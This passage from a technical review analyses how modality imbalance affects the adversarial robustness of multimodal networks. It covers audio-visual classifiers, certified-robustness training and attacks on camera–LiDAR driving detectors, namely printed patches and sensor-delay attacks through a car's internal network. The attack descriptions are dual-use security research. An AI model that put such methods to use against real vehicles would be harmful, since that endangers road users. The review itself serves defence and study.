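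The jointly trained network relies more on audio than on vision. Removing the sound lowers its performance by 41 percentage points, while removing the pictures lowers it by 16. The network is also far more vulnerable to attacks on audio. Attacking the audio lowers performance by 53 points, while the same attack on vision lowers it by 3.

This agrees with the view that an attacker should target the dominant modality, but reliance alone doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Removing audio does about 2.5 times as much damage as removing vision, while attacking audio does about 20 times as much as attacking vision. These ratios are only a rough guide, because accuracy isn't proportional to either product in the bound, but they suggest that audio is also the more fragile input here. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides some direct evidence: on Kinetics-Sounds, it estimates Lipschitz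 constants of 8.74 for the audio encoder and 6.31 for the visual encoder of a jointly trained network. These figures leave out the final layer's weights, so they measure the fragility of the features separately from the weight the network gives them.

The shared budget would also favour the audio attack if the audio input has fewer values than the images. An L2 change of 1.0 can alter each of 10,000 values by 0.01, but each of 150,000 values by only about 0.0026.

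Gradient Blending nearly doubles the baseline's accuracy without sound, from 0.230 to 0.430, so the network depends much less on audio. Yet accuracy under the audio attack rises only from 0.110 to 0.157, so a network can evidently learn to work without a sensor and still be vulnerable to attacks on it.

An earlier experiment on the same collection had the opposite outcome. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, used a video encoder that processes motion and a different audio encoder. Their network scored 86.5% on clean clips, 6.6% under a PGD attack on the video, and 85.6% under an attack on the audio. They describe video as the dominant modality in this task and note that audio alone performs poorly. Audio is therefore not inherently the weak point of these clips. The dominant modality was the better target in both experiments,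 although changing the encoders probably changed how fragile each modality was as well as which one dominated.

Li and colleagues found a less clear difference in vulnerability between the two inputs on AudioSet, a much larger collection of sound events. Their network scored 0.427 mAP on clean clips, 0.339 with the video attacked, 0.310 with the audio attacked and 0.182 with both attacked.

### When rebalancing lowers robustness

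Rebalancing did no harm on Kinetics-Sounds, but on UCF101, where the inputs are a colour frame and optical flow, it made the network easier to attack. When Yang and colleagues attacked both inputs together using PGD with a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 0.431 for plain joint training, 0.377 for OGM, 0.292 for PMR and 0.205 for Gradient Blending. Gradient Blending was the most vulnerable of the four despite having the highest clean accuracy, 0.784 against 0.742 for joint training.

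The last row of the worked example suggests a possible explanation. Du and colleagues found that joint training leaves the optical-flow encoder badly undertrained on this dataset. If flow is also fragile, a method that makes the network use it more will make the network easier to attack. Attacking colour and flow separately in each network would test this. The rebalancing methods may also have made both encoders more sensitive, which would lower robustness whichever modality was fragile to begin with.

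Zhang and Zhang report a similar problem with random noise. With Gaussian noise in the optical flow of half the examples, joint training scored 71.8%, PMR 66.4% and OGM 59.6%. Their comparisons with joint training deserve some caution, however, because this baseline strangely scored higher with noise in the colour frames (78.1%) than without any noise (74.0%).

Rebalancing doesn't always make encoders more fragile. Zhang and Zhang also tested GMML, which rescales each branch's gradients, on Kinetics-Sounds. It lowered the audio constant from 8.74 to 6.52 and the visual constant from 6.31 to 5.18, and raised the average lead of the correct class from 1.82 to 2.41. According to the bound, all three changes should improve robustness. Whether a rebalancing method improves robustness therefore depends on how it changes the encoders, which is hard to judge from its clean accuracy.

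### Training for a higher bound

Yang and colleagues used their formula to design a training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), which aims to enlarge the weaker modality's margin and then choose weights suited to each modality's fragility. In an ordinary network, the same final-layer weights determine both the margins and the factors, so improving one can worsen the other.

CRMT therefore changes the final layer. Within each modality, the weight vector for each class must have length 1 and be orthogonal to the vectors for all the other classes. A separate adjustable number, a, sets how much each modality counts towards each class. This lets the network learn good features without changing how it combines them.

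Training has two steps. The first uses the normal classification loss plus a penalty for small margins. With only two classes, the penalty for one example is

log(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂))

where m is now the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score within one modality. If the margins are 3 and 0.5, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.61, so about 92% of the penalty's push goes to the modality with the smaller margin. The penalty therefore continues to train the weaker branch even when the stronger one has left almost no shared error.

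The second step freezes the encoders and the lists of class weights, and adjusts only the numbers a to raise the average lower bound over the training examples. This can reduce the weight on a fragile modality, so it addresses the case in the worked example where simple balancing backfires.

The first step can enlarge a margin without improving the bound, because the network can scale up all of a branch's features, which raises the Lipschitz constant at the same rate. The penalty rewards this scaling as much as a real improvement in the features, and the second step can't repair the encoders because they are frozen by then.

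Yang and colleagues also combined CRMT with adversarial training, which attacks the training examples and teaches the network to classify them correctly anyway. On Kinetics-Sounds, with the same single-modality PGD attacks as before, they found:

| Training | Clean | Vision attacked | Audio attacked | Vision missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.480 | 0.230 |
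| Adversarial training | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.369 | 0.482 | 0.262 |
| CRMT | 0.758 | 0.682 | 0.327 | 0.560 | 0.591 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 0.762 | 0.698 | 0.464 | 0.547 | 0.626 |

CRMT triples the accuracy under the audio attack, though some of that gain reflects its higher clean accuracy. It also reverses which modality the network relies on more. The CRMT network loses about 20 points without pictures and about 17 without sound, so vision is now slightly more important. But an attack on audio still lowers accuracy by 43 points, compared with 8 for an attack on vision. With adversarial training added, the network depends even more clearly on vision, yet attacks on audio still do more damage.

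Yang and colleagues present these results as support for reducing modality preference, and lower preference did accompany better robustness. The remaining gap is stronger evidence for the rival view. Once vision was the dominant modality, an attacker with equal numerical budgets would have done better in this case to choose the target by fragility than by reliance.

### How much of the gain comes from CRMT

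CRMT looks less impressive when an attacker changes both inputs. With a PGD budget of 0.5, the accuracies on three datasets were:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGG-Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.268 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| Gradient Blending | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial training | 0.507 | 0.598 | 0.409 |
| CRMT | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.124 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.414 |

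CRMT alone is less robust than adversarial training alone on all three datasets. On UCF101 it has almost no effect, and on VGG-Sound it does worse than Gradient Blending. Adding it to adversarial training gains 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds but half a point or less on the other two, a difference that could easily come from random initialization. On those two datasets, most of the protection therefore comes from training on attacks rather than from correcting the network's preference for one modality.

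In an ablation on UCF101, Yang and colleagues tested the parts of CRMT separately. The new final layer didn't improve robustness on its own, which suggests that it isn't responsible for the gains. Each of the two steps improved robustness, especially against larger attacks, and the two together worked best. The second step alone did little to even out the vulnerability of the modalities, probably because changing the weights can't make up for a poorly trained branch.

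Results for large attacks on this dataset may be unreliable if they come from the one-step FGM. In a version of CRMT that repeated its two steps four times, accuracy under FGM was 0.392 with an attack budget of 1.0 and 0.363 with a budget of 3.0. Tripling the budget should normally reduce accuracy much more. A single large step in a fixed direction can overshoot the region where the network makes mistakes, so PGD would be a better test.

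### Extensions of the bound

*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to decision-level fusion, provided that the network computes complete class scores from each modality and then takes a weighted average of them. The formula has the same form, with the averaging weights in place of the integration factors.

Many methods improve the weaker modality by training it to imitate the dominant one. In an experiment with audio and video, Gong and colleagues found that as the video branch learned to imitate the audio branch, it began to misclassify examples that it had previously classified correctly and the audio branch had not. Their alternative lets the dominant modality teach the weaker one only which classes to rule out. This should preserve more of the weaker modality's independent information, which the network needs if the dominant sensor is attacked.

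Gong and colleagues also infer from the bound that larger margins make a network more robust, but this holds only if the Lipschitz constants don't grow as well. For example, doubling all of a network's scores doubles every margin without making any decision harder to change.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures a modality's leverage directly, multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient at those features. In a plain late-fusion network with two classes, that gradient equals the integration factor c times the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, so the measure is closely related to the bound. The paper uses the measure to divide an attacker's budget among the modalities, and the attack became stronger when it concentrated on the most vulnerable ones. The paper's defence penalises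 large gradients during adversarial training, with reported robustness gains of 12.7%, 22.2% and 11.2% on three datasets. However, these attacks alter the features directly, while a real attacker has to work through the encoder. The measure therefore leaves out how easily changes to the raw input can produce the required changes in the features.

A guarantee also needs constants that are large enough. Zhang and Zhang estimate theirs from how strongly each encoder stretches small changes around particular examples, then use them to calculate a "certified" radius. An encoder may be more sensitive at inputs they didn't test, so the true radius could be smaller than the certified one. Such estimates are still useful for comparing networks, but they don't rule out a successful attack.

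### Beyond a plain sum

The original proof needs each margin to depend on one input alone. That fails when the branches exchange information before the final layer. Yang and colleagues extend the bound by adding constants for how strongly each input affects the other modality's margin. If t₂₁ is the effect of input 1 on margin 2, the denominator for an attack on input 1 becomes

c₁t₁₁ + c₂t₂₁

In the balanced network of the worked example, both bounds were 2.0. If input 1 could move margin 2 as easily as margin 1, the bound for an attack on input 1 would fall to 2.5 / (1.25 + 1.25) = 1.0. Exchanging information earlier can give the attacker a second way to change the decision, even when the final layer weights the two branches equally.

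CRMT also helps less in such networks. On Kinetics-Sounds, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack on both inputs by 20 points with plain late fusion, but by only 1.5 points, from 0.321 to 0.336, with a network that exchanges features at intermediate depths. With a transformer trained from scratch on VGG-Sound, the gain was 1.4 points, from 0.326 to 0.340. Yang and colleagues applied only CRMT's first step to this transformer because the network does not meet the assumptions of the second. A pretrained transformer on Kinetics-Sounds gained more, from 0.087 to 0.208, but was still very vulnerable.

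Attention makes the analysis harder still, because the weights the network uses to combine features depend on the input. *CLARGA* (2025) gives a comparable bound for a missing modality in a network with attention. Losing the modality changes the output by at most the product of its fusion weight, the Lipschitz constants and the size of the input. But the proof assumes fixed attention coefficients, so it doesn't cover an attacker who increases the network's weight on the altered sensor.

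Camera–LiDAR detectors differ from these classifiers in most ways that matter here. BEVFusion passes its stacked features through several nonlinear layers and predicts many boxes at once, so no single lead of one class score over another determines whether the whole output is right. Its inputs are full driving scenes, whereas the tests above used a few still frames with a short soundtrack or optical flow. Yang and colleagues' attacker also knows the network's weights and edits the recorded data directly, which is much easier than changing what a sensor measures on the road.

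*MMCert* (Wang, 2024) offers a guarantee that avoids some of these assumptions. The method repeatedly selects random parts of both inputs, runs the network on them each time and combines the predictions. An attacker who changes only a few pixels leaves many of the random selections untouched, which limits the effect on the combined prediction. Because *MMCert* needs only the network's predictions, it doesn't require linear fusion or an estimate of each encoder's sensitivity. One of its tests was road segmentation from colour and depth images, a task much closer to driving than recognising actions in clips. However, the guarantee assumes a limit on the number of pixels an attacker changes in each image, so it doesn't cover an attack that alters every pixel slightly.

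## Attack experiments on camera–LiDAR detectors

The robustness bound is too simple to predict which sensor of a camera–LiDAR detector an attacker should target, but several groups have attacked such detectors directly. Attacks through the camera can succeed even when a detector seems to rely little on its images. But when researchers delay the data from either sensor, the detector is often more vulnerable to the LiDAR delay.

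### Patches on a vehicle

Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion detectors and, for comparison, BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. They altered the images but not the LiDAR data. Their attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and uses gradients to design a printed pattern that lowers the detector's confidence in the objects it finds. The aim is to make objects disappear, because the detectors in these tests discarded any box with confidence below 0.3.

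In one test, Cheng and colleagues digitally added the pattern to a *nuScenes* scene of 260 frames, where it covered about a ninth of the rear of a vehicle driving just ahead of the car. They designed the pattern on the first half of the frames and tested it on the second half. The six detectors' average confidence in the patched vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while their detection of other objects hardly changed. Each detector's own average ended below the cut-off.

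If reliance on the camera predicted vulnerability, detectors that gain more from the camera would lose more performance under this attack. The table compares each detector's gain from adding the camera, taken from its published scores, with its losses under attack. The last column shows results from a separate test with a patch on the road.

| Detector | Gain from the camera (mAP points) | Confidence in the patched vehicle, before → after | Fall in confidence (%) | Fall in mAP with a road patch (%) |
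|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 8.8 | 0.714 → 0.219 | 69 | 38 |
| UVTR | 4.5 | 0.894 → 0.189 | 79 | none |
| TransFusion | 3.4 | 0.655 → 0.070 | 89 | none |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 3.0 | 0.712 → 0.168 | 76 | 57 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.7 | 0.658 → 0.110 | 83 | none |
| PointAugmenting | – | 0.734 → 0.177 | 76 | 1 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | – | 0.955 → 0.095 | 90 | 1 |

How much a detector gains from its camera doesn't predict how much confidence it loses under attack. DeepInteraction gains only 0.7 points from its camera (0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1), yet its confidence in the patched vehicle fell by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT gains the most from its camera but lost the least confidence. TransFusion ended with less confidence in the vehicle than BEVFormer did, even though BEVFormer has no LiDAR.

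This arithmetic is rough because the figures measure different things. The gains are averages over ten classes and a large set of scenes, while the falls are changes in confidence for one vehicle over about 130 frames. Another vehicle might well produce a different order. The gains also come from comparing separately trained versions of each detector, so they measure how useful the camera is rather than how much the fusion network relies on it. A fusion network could rely on images for some decisions that a LiDAR-only version would make correctly without them.

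That may be what happens in DeepInteraction. Its candidate objects come from LiDAR, but the fused features help determine each one's confidence score. On clean data, the images mostly confirm what LiDAR has already found, so a detector trained without them performs almost as well. But if an attacker alters the images so that they strongly indicate that no vehicle is present, the fused features can lower the vehicle's confidence score below the cut-off.

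The LiDAR data probably contained enough evidence to find the patched vehicle. The vehicle was close to the car carrying the sensors, and in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, a LiDAR-only detector found 84% of labelled objects within 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the same frames with blank images, which would show whether false camera evidence does more harm than no camera evidence. They also didn't run a matching attack on the LiDAR. Their results are good evidence that a network can be attacked through a sensor it relies on little, but they don't show that the camera is a better target than the LiDAR.

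### Patches on the road

The second test used a patch on the ground in front of a car waiting at a traffic light, meant to hide all nearby objects. The patch worked on only two detectors, lowering BEVFusion-PKU's score from 82.4 to 35.3 mAP and BEVFusion-MIT's from 88.6 to 55.3. The other detectors' scores changed by less than 1.5%, and UVTR's rose slightly.

Here too, how much a detector gains from its camera is a poor predictor of how much it loses under attack. BEVFusion-PKU lost the most, although it gains less from its camera than UVTR or TransFusion, which lost nothing.

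The design of the image network is a better explanation. Cheng and colleagues mapped which parts of an image each detector was sensitive to, using an optimiser that could alter any part of the image but was penalised for altering more than necessary. The sensitive areas lay on vehicles and pedestrians in most detectors, but covered the whole scene, including empty road, in the two BEVFusion detectors.

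Both BEVFusion detectors extract image features with a Swin Transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. DeepInteraction, UVTR, TransFusion and BEVFormer use a ResNet, whose small filters respond mainly to nearby pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This suggests that engineers can change how vulnerable the camera input is to attack without redesigning the fusion step. The evidence would be stronger if they had also repeated the road attack on the retrained detector and checked whether it relied on the camera as much as before.

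The road patch also worked outside the original dataset, at least on BEVFusion-PKU. In a driving simulator, it cut average precision for pedestrians from 45.7 to 18.4. Cheng and colleagues also printed the patch, photographed three people near it with a phone and put the photographs into 30 *nuScenes* frames. Average detection confidence for the three people fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The LiDAR data still came from the original recording, in which other people stood in roughly the same places, so the test was physical only for the camera input.

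With a larger patch, the attack reduced mAP by 59% at nine metres but by only 0.3% at ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch covers too few pixels, but the patch would look only slightly smaller at ten metres than at nine, so something else probably contributed to the drop.

### Delayed sensor data

Delays are easier to compare across sensors than changes to pixels and laser points, because delays to either sensor can be measured in seconds. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe a delay attack called DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). An attacker with access to a car's internal network makes the detector combine current data from one sensor with genuine but outdated data from the other.

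The first tests used MVXNet, an older detector, on the KITTI dataset, which was recorded at about ten frames a second. Delaying the camera by up to five frames had almost no effect. Delaying LiDAR by one frame reduced the score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 mAP and the scores for pedestrians and cyclists by more than half.

BEVFusion was less one-sided. On *nuScenes*, a delay of one frame had these effects on its mAP:

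| Delayed data | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 61.8 |
| Camera | 57.6 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 49.9 |
| LiDAR | 48.6 | 30.5 | 57.2 | 40.6 |
| Both | 24.8 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 20.4 |

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that camera delays affect BEVFusion only slightly. That is fair for cars and pedestrians, but the average score over all classes fell by almost 11 points, more than half the drop caused by delaying LiDAR. With late images, BEVFusion also scores about the same as its LiDAR-only version, so late images may add little to what it gets from LiDAR alone.

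A five-frame delay harmed BEVFusion no more than a one-frame delay, even though objects would have moved much further. MVXNet, as expected, kept getting worse as the LiDAR delay grew. The BEVFusion result may therefore be partly due to how the experiment produced the delays.

Delaying the sensor that each detector relies on most did more damage than delaying the other. This is partly because a delay tests reliance almost directly. The delayed data are ordinary sensor data, not selected to exploit a weakness in the network. A delay therefore measures how much the detector follows one sensor when the two disagree, whereas the patches of Cheng and colleagues also test how easily an attacker can manipulate the features.

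LiDAR delays are especially harmful because detectors get most of their information about position from LiDAR. Old LiDAR data therefore put boxes where objects used to be. Labelled frames in *nuScenes* are half a second apart. If a one-frame delay is that long, a car approaching at 50 km/h would have moved about seven metres, more than the four metres allowed by the loosest distance limit in the mAP calculation. An old image can cause the detector to misclassify an object, but the current LiDAR data still show where it is.

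Shahriar and colleagues also fed old LiDAR data to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the simulated car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs show that old LiDAR data can cause a crash, but they provide little evidence about imbalance between sensors, because the car's only camera was for traffic lights.

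### Detectors that need both sensors

A second timing study gives a more mixed picture. Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (2025), tested four detectors on four short driving scenes from KITTI. They measured recall, counting a vehicle as found if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than half. Averaged over the four scenes, a delay of 0.2 seconds had these effects:

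| Detector | Recall with no delay | Camera delayed | LiDAR delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| CLOCs | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Frustum-ConvNet | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| VirConv-L | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude, mainly from the results for EPNet, that LiDAR delays do more harm than camera delays. CLOCs and Frustum-ConvNet fail almost completely whichever sensor is delayed, while VirConv-L is fairly robust to either delay.

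The designs of the two most fragile detectors help explain this. Like F-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet uses the image to choose which part of the point cloud to search. If the image is late, it searches the wrong part, and if the LiDAR data is late, it searches the right part but the points are in the wrong places. CLOCs combines object proposals from separate camera and LiDAR detectors, so it has few proposals to combine if the two sets don't match. Either sensor can cause these detectors to fail, so it makes little sense to ask which one dominates.

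VirConv-L combines the sensors early, and Finkenzeller and colleagues argue that a detector can compensate for a delay when it has access to the raw data from both. That is plausible, but they tested only one detector of each type, and VirConv-L is also the newest of the four by three years. Comparing early and late versions of the same detector would be a fairer test.

Longer delays sometimes did less harm. In the highway scene, EPNet's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when its images were 0.4 seconds late, but only to 0.79 when they were 1.6 seconds late. Finkenzeller and colleagues found that this happened when a second vehicle reached the place where the first had been. The detector then combined the image of one vehicle with the LiDAR points from the other, which counted as a correct detection.

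### A tracker that depends on its camera

The critical sensor can also change with the task. Shahriar and colleagues applied the same delays to MMF-JDT, a network that detects cars on KITTI and tracks them from frame to frame. They mainly measured multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which falls when the tracker misses a car, reports one that isn't there or confuses two cars.

MMF-JDT scored 82.1 with no delay and 80.5 with LiDAR delayed by five frames. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the score to 22.1 and raised the number of times the model confused one car with another from 10 to 78. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking a car depends more on its appearance, which the camera records in more detail, than on its exact position.

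If that is right, an attacker would do best to delay the camera when targeting this tracker and the LiDAR when targeting BEVFusion. Reliance would determine the best target in both cases, but the dominant sensor would depend on the network and task. A car that uses several networks may not have a single dominant sensor.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the contrast between detection and tracking. MMF-JDT still scored 80.9 when the attack delayed both sensors by five frames, so the test evidently didn't penalise it for reporting where cars had been half a second earlier. In the BEVFusion test, by contrast, delaying both sensors did the most harm. The tracking result also comes from only one tracker, which Shahriar and colleagues tested only on cars.

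### Why Apollo may be different

In decision-level fusion, the weight given to each sensor probably matters more. Baidu's Apollo driving platform uses this design. Earlier researchers had fooled it by attacking only the LiDAR, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeded because Apollo gave LiDAR results more weight. They expect the success of camera attacks to depend on the same weighting.

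This is a reasonable guess, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test it. Someone could test it by changing the weights in Apollo and repeating both attacks.

Reliance should predict vulnerability better in such a system. Suppose it averages two confidence scores, giving LiDAR a weight of 0.8 and the camera 0.2. An attacker who reduces the camera's score from 1 to 0 lowers the combined score by only 0.2. A small weight doesn't limit the damage this way when a network merges features, because an attacker may be able to change the features by much more than they ever vary on clean data. The robustness bound depends on both weight and fragility for the same reason.

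### When a second sensor helps

However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that fusion was usually more robust to attacks than a single sensor. They built four versions of YOLOv4, which draws 2D boxes on an image instead of locating objects in 3D space. One version used only the camera, one used only LiDAR, and two fused the sensors, either at the input or after extracting features from each. On clean Waymo data, the fusion versions scored 36.1 and 35.0 mAP, compared with 32.2 for the camera and 23.8 for LiDAR.

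The camera is therefore the more informative sensor for this task. Wang and colleagues trained these Waymo networks from scratch because weights pretrained on images might have made the networks ignore LiDAR.

They then attacked one sensor at a time with PGD, shifting either the pixel values or the positions of the laser points. The fusion networks generally did better than a network that used only the attacked sensor. Fusing at the input helped most when the attacker could change the whole image. In their other tests, early and late fusion performed almost the same.

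On KITTI, the version that fused at the input was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it used LiDAR even less than it did on Waymo. But they infer the low reliance from the robustness, so the result isn't evidence that low reliance causes robustness. The clean scores also give their explanation little support, because adding LiDAR to the camera raised the score by almost the same amount on both datasets, 3.7 points on KITTI and 3.9 on Waymo.

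Wang and colleagues also tested AVOD, another fusion detector, and found that both of its inputs were vulnerable, LiDAR more so than the camera. AVOD places its laser points on a map seen from above, which preserves small shifts in their positions. The YOLO versions convert the points into a depth image and fill in the gaps, which smooths some of the shifts away. The researchers think this is why LiDAR attacks worked better on AVOD than on the YOLO versions. If so, a sensor can be more vulnerable in one detector than in another for reasons unrelated to how much either detector relies on it.

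### Protecting one sensor at the expense of the other

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but training against attacks on one sensor often made the networks easier to attack through the other. The effect was strongest in networks trained on attacks that changed the whole image, and these networks did much worse under LiDAR attacks.

Some of this loss comes from lower accuracy before any LiDAR attack. Training on whole-image attacks reduced the clean score of the network that fused at the input from 36.1 to 20.0 mAP. The network may also have learned to rely less on images and more on LiDAR, which would make attacks on LiDAR more effective. Measuring its reliance on each sensor before and after the training would show whether this happened.

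Training against attacks on one sensor often failed to protect even that sensor. Training with attacks confined to the areas around cars worked better than training with attacks on the whole input, and it caused a smaller loss of robustness to attacks on the other sensor. Training against attacks on both sensors at once worked better still, but the improvement was small. Every fusion network trained this way was less robust than the original to LiDAR attacks confined to cars.

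### Two clean inputs against one

With a third input, the clean sensors outnumber the attacked one. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested whether that is enough to protect the network in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022). Their KITTI detector combined a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They also tested a network that recognised kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound, and another that judged a speaker's sentiment from video, sound and text.

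An attack on any one input could make these networks fail, even though the other two inputs still contained the right information. A fusion network did not always do better than a network with only the attacked input. This differs from what Wang and colleagues found, but they used different networks and attacks and claim only that fusion is usually more robust.

These results fit better with the idea that standard fusion layers pass on extreme features from any input, whatever its usual importance, than with over-reliance on one input. If a network relied mainly on one of its three inputs, attacks on the other two should have had little effect.

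Yang and colleagues' defence supports the same conclusion. They added a small network that compares the features from all the inputs and estimates which input, if any, doesn't match the others. The fusion layer then gives most weight to a combination that leaves that input out. They trained these new parts and the later layers on attacked examples but kept the feature extractors fixed. On KITTI, the defence improved robustness to attacks on a single input by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

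Since the feature extractors didn't change, the clean branches must already have contained much of the information needed to resist the attack. The fusion step was therefore a large part of the problem in these networks, and better training of a neglected branch would not have been enough. It is less clear how well the idea would work with one camera and one LiDAR. With three inputs, the network can reject the one that conflicts with the other two, but with only two, it has to detect signs of tampering in one of them.

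### Cost and access

An attacker can't always reach the sensor whose failure would do the most damage. Someone beside a road can put up a printed pattern, but can't easily delay the data inside a passing car. They would need special equipment to create false LiDAR points from outside the car.

Cheng and colleagues designed their patch in only about 15 hours on one graphics card, but their attacker also needs the detector's weights and recordings of the target vehicle or place. Keeping models secret would probably give manufacturers some protection, since Wang and colleagues found that image attacks designed on one network were weaker against another.

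A timing attacker needs access to the car's internal network and some knowledge of its layout, but not the detector's weights, because a delay involves no search for a harmful pattern. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that meeting these requirements is not trivial and that random delays in a real network could make the attack less precise.

These differences largely reconcile the two views of the best target. An attacker who is already inside the network can probably delay either sensor's data with about the same effort, so the better target is the sensor the detector relies on most, which is usually LiDAR for 3D detection. For an attacker outside the car, one sensor costs much more to attack than the other, and a cheap attack on the camera may be more attractive even if a successful attack on LiDAR would do more harm.

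The choice of sensor also depends on the attacker's goal. A patch on a vehicle can hide that vehicle and leave the rest of the scene intact, whereas a LiDAR delay disturbs the detector's input for the whole scene. An attacker who wanted to hide one vehicle might therefore prefer to attack the camera, regardless of which sensor the detector relied on more.

### From experiments to deployed vehicles

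Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Shahriar and colleagues tested their attacks on a complete vehicle or traced any incident in a deployed vehicle to modality imbalance. When Cheng and colleagues did their work, the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware still merged finished detections from each sensor, so neither used the detectors the group attacked. That has begun to change, since Shahriar and colleagues list Autoware among the driving systems that use BEVFusion.

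Investigators would find it difficult to prove that imbalance caused a crash. If a car failed to react to a pedestrian whom its LiDAR had recorded clearly, the cause could also be a fault in tracking or planning. They would need the sensor recordings and the network itself to rerun the same frames with one sensor's data replaced. This would show only which sensor the network had relied on. To find out whether joint training caused that reliance, they would also have to probe the neglected branch and compare it with one trained alone.

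## Trials of rebalancing methods on general benchmarks

Joint training can leave a branch of a fusion network poorly trained, so many researchers have tried changing how these networks learn. A rebalancing method slows the branch that is ahead, strengthens the one that is behind, or does both. Most trials use short clips with a single label. The reported gains are often large, but some have little to do with balance.

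### Weighting the losses

Wang, Tran and Feiszli proposed Gradient Blending as a remedy for their failing video classifiers. It keeps the fused network's output head and loss, adds a separate head and loss for each branch, and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. The weights depend on how each head behaves over a few epochs.

The formula reuses the two parts of the researchers' overfitting ratio, which are O, the growth in the gap between held-out and training loss, and G, the fall in held-out loss. Each head's loss gets the weight

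w = (1/Z) × G / O²

where Z makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the gap grows by 0.4 for the audio head while its held-out loss falls by 0.2. The figures are 0.2 and 0.3 for the visual head, and 0.3 and 0.3 for the fused head. G/O² is then 1.25, 7.5 and 3.33, which gives weights of 0.10 for audio, 0.62 for vision and 0.28 for the fused output. Because the formula squares O, a head that overfits twice as much gets a quarter of the weight.

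The formula gives more weight to whichever branch is still learning something useful, so a neglected branch that mostly memorises gets a small weight. But each branch now has its own error, which remains even when the other branch gets the answer right, so the main effect is to strengthen the weak branch.

### Scaling the gradients

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, wanted to avoid the cost of training extra heads. Their method, OGM-GE, slows the stronger branch instead. It relies on the fact that a simple late-fusion network adds up a contribution from each branch, so each contribution can serve as a rough prediction by that branch alone. For an audio-visual network, each training step works as follows:

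1. Take the audio contribution to the class scores, add half of the constant b, and convert the result into probabilities.
2. Record the probability of the correct class, and add up these values over the batch.
3. Do the same for the visual branch, and divide the larger sum by the smaller to get the ratio ρ.
4. Multiply the gradients of the stronger branch's encoder by 1 − tanh(a × ρ), where a sets the strength of the method. Leave the weaker encoder's gradients unchanged.
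5. Add random noise to the gradients of both encoders.

If the audio branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on average and the visual branch 0.3, the ratio is 2. With a = 0.5, the factor is 1 − tanh(1), or 0.24, so the audio encoder learns at about a quarter of its normal speed. The visual branch benefits only indirectly, because the shared error stays large for longer.

The factor drops suddenly once the ratio passes 1. With a = 0.5, a ratio just above 1 gives a factor of 0.54, so a branch that is barely ahead loses almost half of its gradient. Some of the same researchers removed this jump in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Their new factor is 1 − a × tanh(ρ − 1), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.62 at a ratio of 2.

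They also propose OPM, which randomly withholds the stronger branch's features during training, with probability

q × (1 + λ × tanh(ρ − 1))

where q is a base rate and λ controls how much the rate rises with the ratio. With q = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and a ratio of 2, the network has to do without the stronger branch about 41% of the time. The weaker branch then faces the full error by itself. On CREMA-D, the set of emotional speech clips, OPM raised accuracy from 66.9% to 75.1% and the revised OGM raised it to 74.6%. The gains were much smaller on VGG-Sound, where joint training scored 52.7%, OPM 54.1% and OGM 53.6%.

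Most of OGM-GE's improvement over joint training on CREMA-D could have come from the noise it adds in its last step, without any rebalancing. Gradients from small random batches are noisy, and this noise often helps a network do well on new data. Scaling down a gradient also scales down its noise, so Peng and colleagues put some back. Joint training scored 51.7%, gradient scaling alone 59.0%, and scaling with noise 61.9%. Noise alone reached 60.2%, although it does not favour the weaker branch.

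The 2022 baseline is also suspiciously low. In the 2024 paper, plain joint training with the same batch size and learning rate scores 64.7% on CREMA-D, which is 13 points above that baseline and higher than OGM-GE scored in 2022. Both papers use an 18-layer ResNet for each branch and one frame per clip, so some other training detail must explain the gap between the baselines.

### Prototypes and teachers

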